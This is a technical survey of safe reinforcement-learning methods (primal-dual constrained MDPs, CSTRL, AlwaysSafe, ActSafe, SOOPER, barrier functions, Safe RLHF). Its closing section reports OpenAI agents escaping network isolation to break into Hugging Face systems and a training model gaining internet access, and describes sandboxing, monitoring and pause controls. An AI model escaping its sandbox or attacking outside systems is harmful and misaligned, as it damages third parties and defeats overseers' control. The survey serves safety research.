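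This compromise explains the exponent of 0.93 in the theorem. The proof bounds each episode's violation by three terms: the distance between the current policy and the resting point, a term proportional to τ·λ_max, and a term proportional to 1/λ_max. Setting τ = K^(−1/7) and making λ_max grow like K^(1/14) shrinks the last two terms like K^(−1/14). Over K episodes they add up to K^(13/14), or about K^0.93. The standard method has a bound of order √K, but only on the signed sum of violations. Even when the agent can calculate the value of every policy exactly, the damped method needs on the order of 1/ε¹⁰ rounds to come within ε of the best safe policy, so halving the error takes about a thousand times as many rounds.

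The theorem allows every episode to exceed the safety limit slightly. To make most episodes strictly safe, Müller and colleagues tighten the limit by an amount of order K^(−0.035), where K is the number of episodes, and the share of unsafe episodes then shrinks at the same rate. Ignoring constants, K^(−0.035) is still about 0.6 after a million episodes, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing for a training run of realistic length. It does show that violations cannot continue forever at a constant rate, which no earlier bound for an efficient primal-dual method had shown.

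Müller and colleagues say the algorithm needs no prior knowledge, although the theorem's settings for η and λ_max depend on the safety gap. In their simulations, they chose the settings by trial because the theoretical ones would have needed many episodes to show any benefit. They also found that changing the step size of the standard method affected how quickly the policy swung back and forth, but not how far.

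Zuo and He (2025), in *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, credit Ghosh and colleagues (2024) with a primal-dual method that achieves a faster rate, with the sum of excesses growing like √K. Müller and colleagues object that the method's running time is exponential.

### An unknown limit

The methods so far assume that the designer can state the limit. Zuo and He study the case where the limit is unknown, as when an autonomous car enters a country with different traffic laws. In their model, the agent observes a noisy value of the limit at every step, along with the reward and the cost. It estimates the limit by averaging the values from a window of recent episodes, which covers a fixed fraction γ of all episodes so far. For a state-action pair visited N times in the window, the estimate has a confidence radius of about 2H√(log(mSAHK/δ)/N), where m is the number of constraints.

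Their algorithm, SPOT, is a primal-dual method in which the designer can use either end of this interval as the limit. If the estimated limit is 10 and the radius is 2, the pessimistic limit is 8 and the optimistic limit is 12. The designer can also use a weighted average of the two, so a weight of one quarter on the optimistic limit gives a limit of 9. Zuo and He prove bounds for the two extremes and expect the proofs to extend to the weighted averages.

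In the bounds below, 𝒩 is the largest number of next states that any action can lead to. The table leaves out logarithms and terms that do not grow with K.

| Limit | Reward regret | Total violation |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | H²√(S𝒩K) + (1 + mρ)·H²√(SAK/γ) | (1 + 1/ρ)·H²√(mS𝒩K) + mH²√(SAK/γ) |
| Optimistic | H²√(S𝒩K) + (1 + mρ′)·H²√K | (1 + 1/ρ′)·H²√(mS𝒩K) + mH²√K + H²√(mSAK/γ) |

Zuo and He call ρ and ρ′ Slater gaps, but they define each as a difference in reward divided by a safety margin. A pessimistic limit leaves a smaller margin, so ρ is normally larger than ρ′.

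All four bounds grow like √K. The pessimistic choice has a higher bound on reward regret because its second term contains an extra factor of √(SA/γ). With 20 states, four actions and a window covering half the episodes, this factor is about 12.6.

Zuo and He conclude that the pessimistic choice also leads to less violation, but the bounds support this only weakly. With one constraint and the same numbers, the terms that depend on γ and the extra mH²√K add up to 12.6 H²√K for the pessimistic limit and 13.6 H²√K for the optimistic one. With four constraints, they add up to 50.6 H²√K and 29.3 H²√K. The factor 1 + 1/ρ favors the pessimistic choice, since it is smaller under a pessimistic limit. These are all upper bounds on violation, so a method with a higher bound may still violate less.

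A pessimistic limit does not make every episode safe either. SPOT starts with a constraint penalty of zero and uses optimistic estimates of the quantity it constrains, so it can exceed even a cautious limit early in training. Its violation bound also applies to a signed sum, so episodes under the limit can offset episodes over it. Zuo and He allow the limits to change over time, but their accuracy theorem compares the estimate with a single fixed value. If the true limit drifts, an average over half of all past episodes may lag behind it by more than the confidence radius.

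### How much the designer has to know

*Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) compared three levels of prior knowledge in the harder setting where rewards can change arbitrarily from one episode to the next. The total violation of its basic algorithm grows sublinearly with the number of episodes. An agent that knows a strictly safe policy can mix it with the basic algorithm's policy to satisfy the constraints in every episode. If the agent knows only that such a policy exists, it can first estimate one, and its total violation then stays below a constant.

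Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, extended this approach to problems with several rewards, such as a robot's speed and its energy efficiency. A designer states a preference by giving each reward a weight wᵢ, and the agent minimises

μ · log Σ exp( wᵢ [ Vᵢ* + ι − Vᵢ(π) ] / μ ),

where Vᵢ* is the most that any safe policy can earn on reward i, and ι and μ are small positive constants. For small μ this is nearly the largest weighted shortfall, so a policy cannot make up for a very poor result on one reward by doing well on the others. Li and colleagues prove that varying the weights reaches every safe Pareto optimal policy, meaning every safe policy that no other safe policy can improve on for one reward without doing worse on another. Deleting the unsafe policies from an unconstrained solution would not be enough, because the best safe policies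 may all be inferior to some unsafe one.

#### A safe policy with known costs

Their main algorithm, CSTRL, starts with a strictly safe policy and its costs. In each episode the agent works out a promising candidate policy from optimistic estimates, and then calculates a pessimistic cost C for it. If C is above the limit, the agent runs the safe policy with probability

ψ = (C − d) / (C − b)

and the candidate otherwise. If the limit is 10, the safe policy costs 6 and the candidate might cost 14, then ψ is 1/2 and the expected cost is at most 10. OptPess-LP excludes such a candidate when it plans, whereas CSTRL keeps it and runs it less often. With high probability, every episode meets the limit in expectation before the random draw, although the candidate itself may cost 14.

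After T episodes, the returned policy is within order 1/√T of the best safe one. Each episode takes several runs of the environment, one for the main policy and one for each reward, because the agent also has to learn the values Vᵢ*.

CSTRL has to learn again whenever the preference changes. A second algorithm, PF-CSTRL, explores once without a preference, using its own uncertainty as the reward, and can then compute a safe policy for any weights without further interaction. The leading term in its error bound is larger by a factor of H√S, so with 20 states and ten steps it needs about 2,000 times as many episodes for the same bound. CSTRL uses four runs per episode when there are three rewards, so based on these bounds, PF-CSTRL needs fewer runs in total once the designer wants policies for more than about 500 preferences.

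#### A safe policy with unknown costs

If the agent has a safe policy but does not know its costs, it can measure them by running the policy. Li and colleagues let it continue until the average cost is below the limit by at least three confidence radii. The agent then assumes a cost one radius above the average. This assumption is cautious, but it leaves at least half of the true safety gap. The measurement takes at most

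1 + 8H² · log(4nT/δ) / G²

episodes, where n is the number of constraints. With ten steps per episode, one constraint, a gap of 4, a million planned episodes and δ = 0.05, this is 911 episodes. With a gap of 0.4 it is about 91,000. The agent loses reward during this phase but does not violate the limit, because it runs only the safe policy.

#### Neither the policy nor its costs

Without a safe policy, the agent has to find one. Li and colleagues use another pair of learners for this search, and both ignore reward. One puts the most weight on the constraints that the agent is violating most, and the other looks for a policy that lowers the weighted cost. The search ends when the observed costs are, in total, far enough below every limit that chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The agent's baseline is then a random draw from all the policies it ran during the search. Some of these policies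 may be unsafe, but their average costs are strictly below the limits.

The search takes on the order of (H⁴S²A + nH²)/G² episodes, where G is now the largest safety gap of any policy. For 21 states, two actions, ten steps and a gap of 4, that is about 550,000 episodes before including constant and logarithmic factors, which can be large. In the calculation for OptPess-PrimalDual above, these factors multiplied the corresponding figure by about 4,000. The sum of the excesses is at most H times the length of the search, and with high probability the agent has no violations afterwards. Safe episodes cannot offset unsafe ones in this sum, so the guarantee is stronger than that of Liu and colleagues.

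The table orders the methods by how much the agent knows at the outset.

| Prior knowledge | Method | Violation during learning |
|---|---|---|
| A strictly safe policy and its costs | CSTRL, PF-CSTRL | None |
| A strictly safe policy | The same, after measuring its costs | None |
| The cost of a strictly safe policy, but not the policy | OptPess-PrimalDual | Signed total stays bounded |
| The size of the safety gap | Damped primal-dual method | Sum of excesses grows like K^0.93 |
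| That a strictly safe policy exists | CSTRL after a search | Sum of excesses stays bounded |

The guarantees do not weaken steadily from top to bottom, partly because the last method is newer and uses its first episodes only to search for a safe policy. A primal-dual agent pursues reward from the first episode and learns about safety along the way. If unsafe episodes during the search are acceptable, for example because they happen in a simulator, searching first gives the better guarantee.

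### Known safety dynamics in AlwaysSafe

A designer may know how the dangerous part of the environment works without knowing any safe policy for the whole task. For a delivery robot with a limit on battery use, the designer might know how each movement drains the battery but not where the customers are. *AlwaysSafe* (Simão, Jansen and Spaan, 2021) uses such knowledge to construct a safe policy before training.

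Simão and colleagues merge all states that differ only in features with no effect on present or future costs. In the battery example, two states with the same position and charge would count as one, wherever the customers are. A policy for this smaller, abstract problem has exactly the same expected cost in the full problem. If the designer knows the abstract problem's costs and transition probabilities, the agent can therefore use them to find a policy that meets the cost limit without any data. This policy, which they call the abstract policy, may earn little reward because it has to behave identically in states that differ only in reward. In one of their test problems, moving has a cost of 1 in each of three states but earns a reward of 1, 2 or 3 depending on the state. The abstract problem has a single state, so the abstract policy can't move more often in the states where moving earns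 the most reward.

Meanwhile, the agent learns a second policy for the full problem, which can become optimal but has no safety guarantee. Before each episode, the agent calculates this policy's highest expected cost under any transition model consistent with the data. If that cost is within the limit, the agent runs the policy. Otherwise, it runs the abstract policy. In another version, the agent plans the second policy under a stricter limit, which should help the policy pass this test sooner.

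Simão and colleagues prove for both versions that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost never exceeds the limit.

The proof requires the set of plausible transition models to contain the true one. In their experiments, Simão and colleagues used confidence intervals that were narrower than the theory requires and did not depend on δ, so good safety results there do not directly test the theorem.

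The abstract policy's safety depends on the designer's model rather than on these intervals. If cold weather drains the robot's battery faster and the abstract problem leaves out temperature, the agent may exceed the limit from the first episode. Testing the second policy does not prevent this, because the agent falls back on the abstract policy whenever the second one fails the test.

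## Robots and other continuous systems

A robot arm almost never returns to exactly the same position and speed. An agent that counted its visits to each state, as OptPess-LP and DOPE do, would have a count of zero almost everywhere, and its confidence intervals would never shrink. In a continuous system, the agent has to use what happened in one state to predict what will happen in similar ones. This works only if similar states behave similarly, so the designer has to assume some smoothness.

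### Smoothness instead of counts

Many methods for continuous systems use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives both a prediction and a standard deviation for every input. The designer chooses a kernel k(x, x′), which measures how similar two inputs are. A common choice is

k(x, x′) = exp( −‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ² ),

where the length scale ℓ sets the distance over which the unknown function can change appreciably. After one observation at x₁ with noise variance σ², the variance of the prediction at x is

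k(x, x) − k(x, x₁)² / [ k(x₁, x₁) + σ² ].

The standard deviation is 1 everywhere at first. If the noise variance is 0.1, a single observation at x₁ reduces it to 0.30 there, 0.54 half a length scale away, and 0.82 one length scale away. Three length scales away, it is still practically 1.

The variance formula depends on where the agent made its observations, not on the values it observed. If the designer chooses too long a length scale, the agent becomes overconfident about places it has not observed, and surprising results do not widen its confidence intervals.

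### States that are certainly safe and states that may be

*Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020) gives the example of a rover on Mars that can judge the terrain only after landing. Every state s has an unknown safety value g(s), which must not fall below a threshold h. The number of states is still finite, and the rover knows where each action leads, so it only has to learn the safety values and the reward.

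From a Gaussian process, the rover obtains a lower limit l(s) and an upper limit u(s) for each safety value. The designer also supplies a Lipschitz constant L, the fastest rate at which safety can change with distance. A state s belongs to the pessimistic safe set if some state s′ that the rover has already approved satisfies

l(s′) − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h,

where d(s, s′) is the distance between them. The optimistic safe set uses u in place of l and contains the states that may still turn out to be safe. Suppose h is 10, L is 2 per metre, and the safety value at the rover's position lies between 16 and 20. Judging from that position alone, ground within 3 metres is certainly safe, and ground up to 5 metres away may be.

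A state can be safe but have no safe way out, such as a flat crater floor whose only exits are too steep. Wachi and Sui therefore add two requirements. The rover must be able to reach the new state in one step from approved ground, and to return to approved ground through states in the pessimistic set. Moldovan and Abbeel required a return with a stated probability, but here the transitions are deterministic, so the rover can search for a path.

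The rover first enlarges the pessimistic set by travelling to the state in it with the widest confidence interval, among those that could help it add new states. It then stays inside the set and maximises an optimistic estimate of reward. The rover can end the first stage early to avoid exploring states it will never need. To decide whether to stop, it plans as though it could enter every possibly safe state, using high reward estimates outside the pessimistic set and low ones inside. If this plan still stays inside the set, the rover stops looking for more safe states.

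Wachi and Sui prove that, with high probability, the rover never enters an unsafe state and eventually approves all the ground it could safely learn about to a chosen accuracy. But their bound on how long this takes is proportional to the number of states in the safe region, so it is useless when that region has infinitely many states.

### ActSafe: choosing informative policies

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to whole policies in continuous systems. The next state is f(s, a) plus random noise, and the agent does not know f. After each episode, it fits a model that gives a mean prediction μ(s, a) and a standard deviation σ(s, a). A function counts as plausible if it stays within βσ of μ for all states and actions. The model is "calibrated" if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true f is plausible in every episode.

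Before each episode, the agent solves

maximise E Σ ‖σ(sₜ, aₜ)‖ over policies π and plausible models f,

subject to V_c(π; f′) ≤ d for every plausible model f′.

The first line is optimistic because the agent plans with the plausible model in which it would encounter the most uncertainty. The constraint is pessimistic because the policy has to meet the cost limit even under the worst plausible model. DOPE also chooses the policy and the transition model together, but it starts optimizing reward as soon as it leaves its baseline policy. ActSafe ignores reward for a fixed number of episodes, then replaces the first line with an optimistic estimate of reward.

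To see why the agent needs this first stage, suppose it knows a safe route with a reward of 5, and a better route crosses a bridge. The safety cost must stay below 25, but under the worst plausible model, crossing the bridge could incur a cost of up to 30. Collecting data near the bridge could lower that estimate but earns no reward, so an agent that only pursued reward would stay on the first route forever. CERL, a 2024 algorithm from the same research group, combined a learned model with pessimism about cost but lacked this incentive to enlarge the safe set.

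### What the ActSafe theorem covers

The theorem assumes that the noise is Gaussian, that f and the cost are Lipschitz continuous, and that the agent starts with at least one safe policy. The function f must also belong to the class that the chosen kernel can represent, with a known bound on how sharply it varies. A Gaussian process is provably calibrated for such functions.

The idealised algorithm maintains an explicit set of safe policies. It adds a policy π if the set already contains a policy π′ whose worst-case cost is at most d − D(π, π′), where D is an upper limit on how much the two policies' costs can differ. D grows with the square of the episode length T. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, each costing at most 1, both Lipschitz constants are 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the two policies' actions differ by 0.001 in every state, D is about 100, the maximum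 cost of an episode. If the worst-case cost of π′ is 10 below d, the agent can add only policies whose actions differ from those of π′ by at most about 0.0001.

As and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every episode's policy meets the limit on expected cost. They also prove that the agent comes within ε of the best policy it can reach through a given number of additions to the starting set of safe policies. The agent cannot reach a better policy if no chain of safe policies connects that policy to the starting set. The number of episodes needed grows at least like T⁶/ε², where T is the episode length, so doubling T requires at least 64 times as many episodes.

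Nobody can list all the safe policies of a robot, so the practical version drops the explicit set and accepts any policy whose worst-case cost is within the limit. This is still safe if the model is calibrated, because the true cost cannot exceed the worst case. The definitions do not guarantee that the new set is a subset of the original one, although the paper describes it that way, because a policy far from every known safe policy can still have a low worst-case cost. The proof about near-optimal reward therefore does not automatically apply to the practical version.

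### ActSafe's results

The tests closest to the theory used Gaussian processes on two standard problems, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a moving cart. The pendulum incurred a cost when it rotated faster than 6 units, and the cart when it moved more than 0.5 units from the centre. Over ten episodes of exploration, ActSafe incurred no cost in either problem. A version that planned using only the mean prediction did incur costs, and so did OPAX, an exploration algorithm without safety constraints. ActSafe's caution led to a lower final reward than either of them achieved. Even these tests approximated the theory, because the agent took the highest cost among a sample of simulated trajectories as the worst case and used a large penalty instead of a strict limit.

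Gaussian processes are hard to scale to camera images and millions of observations. For tasks with such data, As and colleagues train an ensemble of neural networks and use the disagreement between their predictions as σ. The agent adds λσ to each step's estimated cost, and the designer chooses the weight λ.

A network with random initial weights contains no information about what is dangerous, so the agent first collected 200,000 steps of data (200 episodes, or 4 per cent of the 5 million training steps) with no safety requirement. After that, it had to keep the expected cost of an episode below 25. On three navigation and pushing tasks with ten random seeds, ActSafe still violated the limit, but much less than three earlier methods did. It earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA, one of those methods.

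When the tasks gave reward only near the goal, ActSafe did much better than a version that pursued reward directly. ActSafe exceeded the limit once, in one of the three tasks. In a cart-pole task with similarly rare rewards, ActSafe learned enough from a million exploration steps, while OPAX needed 1.25 million. OPAX could also explore unsafe regions and spent time on dynamics irrelevant to the task. Protection helped here by reducing the space the agent had to explore, whereas on RCRL's bridge it had helped by making episodes longer.

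A simulator can replace the unsafe warm-up. In another test, the agent trained for 300,000 steps in one simulated environment before As and colleagues changed the motors or the floor friction. Without pessimism, the agent did not always stay within the limit after the change.

### SOOPER's fallback rule

During ActSafe's first stage the agent may collect almost no reward, and the theorem covers only the reward of the final policy. SOOPER, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), pursues reward and information together. It needs a baseline policy, called a policy prior, that meets the cost limit under every model that is plausible at the start. The designer can train this baseline in a simulator with a known error bound, or on recorded data with a penalty for leaving the recorded situations.

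DOPE runs its baseline policy for whole episodes, while SOOPER can switch to it partway through one. At step t, the reward learner proposes an action a, and the agent executes it only if

C + γᵗ · Q(s, a) < d.

Here C is the discounted cost so far in the episode. Q(s, a) is the estimated discounted cost of taking action a and then following the baseline policy, plus a margin λ‖σ‖ for every step. Otherwise the baseline takes over.

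Suppose the limit is 10, the agent has already incurred a cost of 4, and all later costs are discounted to the start of the episode. The model predicts a further cost of 3 if the agent takes the proposed action and then follows the baseline, and the margin for uncertainty is 2. The total is 9, so the agent takes the action. At the next step, the cost so far is 4.5, the predicted further cost is 3.5 and the margin is 2.5. The total of 10.5 exceeds the limit, so the baseline takes over.

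Switching at that point is safe because the previous test established that the agent could take the earlier action and then follow the baseline without exceeding the safety limit. By the same reasoning, each permitted action leaves a way to finish the episode within the limit. This serves the same purpose as returnability but doesn't require a path back to approved states. The published pseudo-code repeats the test at every step, but the proof requires that once the baseline takes over, it stays in control until the episode ends. A recovery policy, by contrast, can hand control back.

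An earlier algorithm, MASE (2023), also intervened before a violation, but it relied on an emergency stop that the agent could use in any state. Wendl and colleagues consider this requirement restrictive.

The theorem prescribes the weight on uncertainty:

λ = C̄ · γ/(1 − γ) · (1 + √n) · β/σ_noise,

where n is the number of state variables, σ_noise is the standard deviation of the noise, and C̄ is the larger of the maximum cost per step and the kernel's maximum value. With γ = 0.99, n = 4, C̄ = 1, β = 2 and a noise level of 0.1, λ is 5,940. If the model's standard deviation is 0.001 at every step, the discounted margins add up to about 594, although no episode can have a discounted cost above 100. With a limit of 25 and a baseline that costs 5, the model's standard deviation would have to fall to about 0.00003 before the agent could do anything except follow the baseline. At this noise level,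 that would take millions of observations of each situation on the baseline's path.

### Training without a constraint

SOOPER's reward learner trains on trajectories simulated by the learned model. A simulated episode ends when the fallback rule would hand control to the baseline, and the agent then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the baseline would still earn. Suppose a fast policy earns 3 before the takeover and the baseline would earn another 4, for a total of 7, while a slower policy stays within the limit and earns 9. Training therefore favors the slower policy, even though the objective contains no cost limit. This method also avoids an error in ordinary Q-learning, which can value a state by an action that the filter will refuse. SOOPER values a blocked route by what the agent will earn after the takeover.

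At every simulated step, the agent also receives a bonus proportional to ‖σ‖, which encourages it to look for higher rewards. The bonus also enlarges the set of permitted behaviour, because new data reduce the margins in Q, so the baseline takes over later or not at all.

Wendl and colleagues tested both the early endings and the bonus. Without the early endings, costs stayed high in a cart-pole task and a simulated race-car task because the agent had no signal that its behaviour would trigger the baseline. With them, the agent used the baseline less as training went on. In the cart-pole task, an intermediate bonus worked best. With a smaller bonus the agent explored too little, and with a larger one it gave up reward to collect data it did not need.

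### SOOPER's theorems

Under the safety theorem, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that the expected discounted cost is at most d in every episode. Discounting weakens this guarantee for long episodes. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 300 counts only about 5 per cent as much as one at the start.

The second theorem bounds the regret over N episodes by a quantity of order

Γ^(7/2) · √N,

where Γ, the maximum information gain, measures how much the data could reveal about the unknown dynamics. It plays a role similar to that of the number of states and actions in the bounds for finite problems. Γ itself grows with N, so the regret bound is sublinear only if Γ grows more slowly than the seventh root of N.

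For the exponential kernel above, a standard result bounds Γ by a power of log N, which grows slowly enough for the regret bound to fall below N eventually. But with four state variables and one action variable, that power is 6, and the regret bound contains (log N)²¹. Ignoring constants, the bound falls below N only after roughly 10¹⁰⁰ episodes. The theorem shows that SOOPER eventually learns under its assumptions, but it cannot explain why the agent learns in a few hundred episodes.

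### From simulation to a race car

The main simulated comparison covered five tasks with five random seeds each. Wendl and colleagues trained the baseline policies under altered dynamics, for example with a different pole length, and then let the agents continue learning under the true ones. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout training in all five tasks, and its final reward matched or exceeded that of every other method that stayed within it. In a separate test, SOOPER started from a baseline trained on two million recorded transitions and again improved on it without exceeding the limit.

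The baseline helped agents learn as well as stay safe. In one navigation task, Wendl and colleagues reduced the goal's radius from 0.3 to 0.15. Agents that started from scratch failed to learn the task within 200 episodes, even with a safe fallback. An agent that started with the baseline's skills but braked whenever the safety test failed learned it, but more slowly than SOOPER.

Two further tests varied the degree of pessimism. In the cart-pole task, raising λ made the agent meet the limit more reliably and reduced its reward only slightly. In a navigation task, three baselines with different degrees of caution all led to near-optimal final policies without violations. The baselines had very different rewards at the start, so a cautious baseline delayed good performance but did not prevent it. All three were pessimistic enough for the change in dynamics they faced, so the test does not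 show what happens when a baseline is not pessimistic enough.

The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that received 60 commands per second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Delays in the motors and motion-capture system made the car harder to control. The baseline came from a simulator, and all further learning took place on the real car. Over five seeds, the final policy earned roughly twice the baseline's reward, and the average cost stayed within the limit throughout training. A second test used a baseline trained on 25,000 real transitions, or about ten minutes of driving, and SOOPER again improved on it while staying within the limit.

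Each collision counted toward the limit in proportion to the car's kinetic energy, so a gentle touch counted much less than a crash at speed, and the car could touch a tyre and still stay within the limit. This is a sensible measure of damage to a small car, but a designer would have to change it for a robot working beside people.

### What the neural-network versions leave unproved

ActSafe and SOOPER both have a proof for an idealised algorithm and a practical version that replaces several of its parts.

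| Part | In the proofs | In the neural-network versions |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Standard deviation of a Gaussian process | Disagreement between networks |
| Calibration | Proved for all states and actions at once | Assumed |
| Allowance for uncertainty | Worst plausible model, or λ from a formula | A weight the designer chooses |
| Policy | Exact solution of the planning problem | Approximate solution by gradient steps |
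| Safety | Limit on expected cost | Average cost of 50 or 128 sampled episodes |

Calibration matters most because both safety proofs depend on it. Networks that learn from the same data can all make the same wrong prediction. If a car has only driven slowly, all the networks may predict that it will turn just as sharply at high speed, when the tyres would actually slip. Judging the risk by how much the networks disagree would then underestimate the danger. Recalibration methods compare a network's predictions with existing data, so they cannot confirm its accuracy in states the agent has never visited.

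Wendl and colleagues report that disagreement gave reliable uncertainty estimates in practice. They also added random errors of up to 0.25 to the actions, which were on a scale from −1 to 1. This breaks the theorem's assumption about noise, but SOOPER still met its limits. These results support the method in the tasks tested, but they depend on a baseline cautious enough to compensate for the model's errors.

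The smoothness assumptions can also fail. In the navigation tasks, the cost jumps from 0 to 1 when the robot hits an obstacle, so it is not Lipschitz continuous. Contact also changes a robot's speed abruptly, so the dynamics are least smooth during a collision.

ActSafe's optimiser adds a further gap because it keeps every intermediate policy within the limit only if its estimates of costs and gradients are unbiased, a condition that As and colleagues acknowledge they cannot formally satisfy. In their tests, the optimiser still produced far fewer unsafe episodes than a primal-dual method.

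### Why zero violations cannot be a general promise

Gaussian noise is unbounded, so under the assumptions of both papers every policy has some chance, however small, of reaching any region of the state space. ActSafe's pendulum test had a cost limit of zero. No policy can have an expected cost of zero there under Gaussian noise, so the theorem does not apply to that test. The test recorded no costs in ten episodes, but this is an empirical result that the theorem does not guarantee.

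Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani (2026), in *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead start from a permitted probability of entering an unsafe state. Their agent learns a policy together with a barrier function B, which assigns a non-negative number to every state. B must be at most η in the starting state and at least ν in every unsafe state, and its expected value may rise by at most c per step. The probability of entering an unsafe state within T steps is then at most

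(η + cT) / ν.

With η = 1, ν = 100 and c = 0.02, the bound is 5 per cent for 200 steps and 21 per cent for 1,000. It can be zero only if both η and c are zero. When a proposed action would break the barrier's conditions, the agent replaces it with one that satisfies them.

The limits on total cost in other methods can also express this probability, although Majumdar and colleagues argue that they cannot. The designer has to assign a cost only to the first entry into an unsafe state, as with the disaster cost suggested for DOPE, and the state has to record whether that entry has happened. A designer could therefore aim for the same 5 per cent with SOOPER by setting its limit to 0.05 without discounting, but such a cost jumps, which again breaks the smoothness assumption.

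The barrier's third condition involves the expected next value of B, which depends on the unknown dynamics. The agent estimates this value by weighting recorded transitions by their similarity to the current state and action. This turns the search for a barrier into a linear programme. The learned barrier approaches a true one as the agent collects more data, so the bound is least reliable at the start of training, when the agent has little data.

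## Safety during the training of language models

A language model that only writes text can do little direct harm during training if nobody acts on its output. An agent built on such a model can also run code and send network requests, so its mistakes during training may affect other people's systems. In July 2026, OpenAI agents looking for solutions to a test got past their network isolation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused research workloads in which its most capable models could execute code or use internet-capable tools, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In September, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days because a model in training had gained limited internet access, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's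 *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

### What OpenAI asks for before a run continues

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind other safety-critical industries use. OpenAI treats that standard as an aspiration and admits that it will be hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

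The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists the guidelines' main measures for training, containing and monitoring the model. Developers should repair training tasks that reward cheating, and track whether the model recognises when it is in a test. They should also use versions of the model from the training run to attack the sandbox, the closed environment in which it trains, and keep tamper-proof records of what agents do. A live monitoring system should alert a person on call and be able to pause the run automatically.

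卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the review that follows the safety case. Another team member looks for flaws in the case and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any one of them can stop the training run. If someone finds a problem that may invalidate the case, such as a new security vulnerability, the developer must be ready to pause every affected run.

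None of this quantifies the remaining risk. The sandbox works like a shield, but in September the model got past it through a fault in the network configuration. Monitoring often takes effect only after the agent has acted. Under OpenAI's August rules, the company aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern, and staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI has since built a control that cuts off a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, but an agent can send a harmful request in much less time.

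OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) concludes that frontier training should have no live internet access. During training, the company relies more on sandboxing and monitoring than it does after deployment, because it is less certain that the model will behave as intended.

### Safe RLHF

Developers commonly adapt language models to people's wishes through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model trains to score well on those predictions. In 2023 Dai and colleagues proposed Safe RLHF, which uses separate models for helpfulness (the reward) and harm (the cost). The language model then maximises

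E[reward] − λ · ( E[cost] − d ),

where d is the cost limit and λ is the Lagrange multiplier from the primal-dual methods described earlier. Because training adjusts λ, developers can set a limit on harm without deciding beforehand how much helpfulness would make up for it.

Like those methods, Safe RLHF may arrive at a policy that meets the limit, but it does not guarantee that the policies it produces during training also meet it. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers may evaluate, inspect or deploy policies from the middle of training.

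### A barrier that acts before the limit

Chen and colleagues require every policy that their algorithm, ZO-LBPG, executes to meet every harmlessness constraint in expectation, including exploratory policies run only to gather information. The algorithm needs these exploratory policies because it has no reward model. It makes a small random change to the language model's parameters, people compare the responses, and the algorithm uses their comparisons to estimate how such a change would affect helpfulness. It is called "zeroth-order" (ZO) because it estimates gradients from these comparisons instead of calculating them directly.

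Harmlessness here is a utility that must stay above a threshold b, and the margin is the amount by which it does so. The algorithm maximises

V_r + η · Σ log( margin of constraint i ),

where V_r is the expected helpfulness and η sets the strength of the barrier. The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as a margin approaches zero. When the algorithm works out which way to change the parameters, each constraint counts with weight η/margin. If η is 0.1, the weight is 0.2 at a margin of 0.5 and 10 at a margin of 0.01. The push away from the limit therefore grows before the policy reaches it, whereas a Lagrange multiplier that starts at zero grows only after a violation.

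Each update has three steps:

1. The algorithm generates responses with the current policy, and several people judge whether each one is acceptable. It converts the proportion of positive answers into a margin. Under the usual logistic rule, 73 per cent approval corresponds to log(0.73/0.27), or about 1. It averages these margins and subtracts an allowance for error, which gives a pessimistic estimate α.
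2. For many of the responses, it changes the policy's parameters slightly in a random direction and generates a second response from the same prompt and random seed. People then say which response is more helpful and which is more harmless. With a shared seed, the two responses stay identical until the policies choose different words, which reduces the noise in the comparison.
3. It combines the answers into an estimated gradient and moves the parameters in that direction, by a limited distance.

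Earlier zeroth-order methods used one random direction for a whole update. Their gradient estimate was right on average but could be far off in any single update, so it could not show that a particular step was safe.

The distance in the last step is at most

α / ( √(Mα) + 2β ),

where β is a pessimistic estimate of how fast the margin changes in the chosen direction, and M limits how quickly that rate can itself change. With α = 0.2, β = 0.5 and M = 1, the parameters can move by at most 0.14, which reduces the margin by no more than 0.08. No update can use up more than half of a margin. A second limit shortens the step further where the objective curves sharply.

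### What the theorem requires

Chen and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − Tδ over T updates, no margin falls below a fixed positive value, cη. The exploratory policies keep at least half that margin because the random changes are too small to remove more. This corresponds to the guarantee in the earlier table that every episode meets the cost limit, including under the exploratory policies. The constraint applies to an expected value, so individual responses may still be harmful.

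The proof assumes that the developer starts with a policy known to meet every constraint with some room to spare. It also assumes that the rule linking a response's harmlessness to people's answers is known, and that the policy changes smoothly with its parameters. Finally, some change in the parameters must improve all the nearly violated constraints at once, which may be impossible if two of them conflict.

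The constant c shrinks exponentially with the number of constraints. Even in the most favourable case, the floor is 0.083η with one constraint and about 0.00001η with three. A smaller floor requires the algorithm to have more precise estimates.

To come within ε of the best safe policy, it needs on the order of

ε⁻⁸ + d⁵ε⁻⁷

human judgements, where d is now the number of trainable parameters. Halving ε multiplies the first term by 256. Chen and colleagues describe the leading term as independent of d, but ignoring constants, even with eight parameters it is the larger term only if ε is below about 0.00003.

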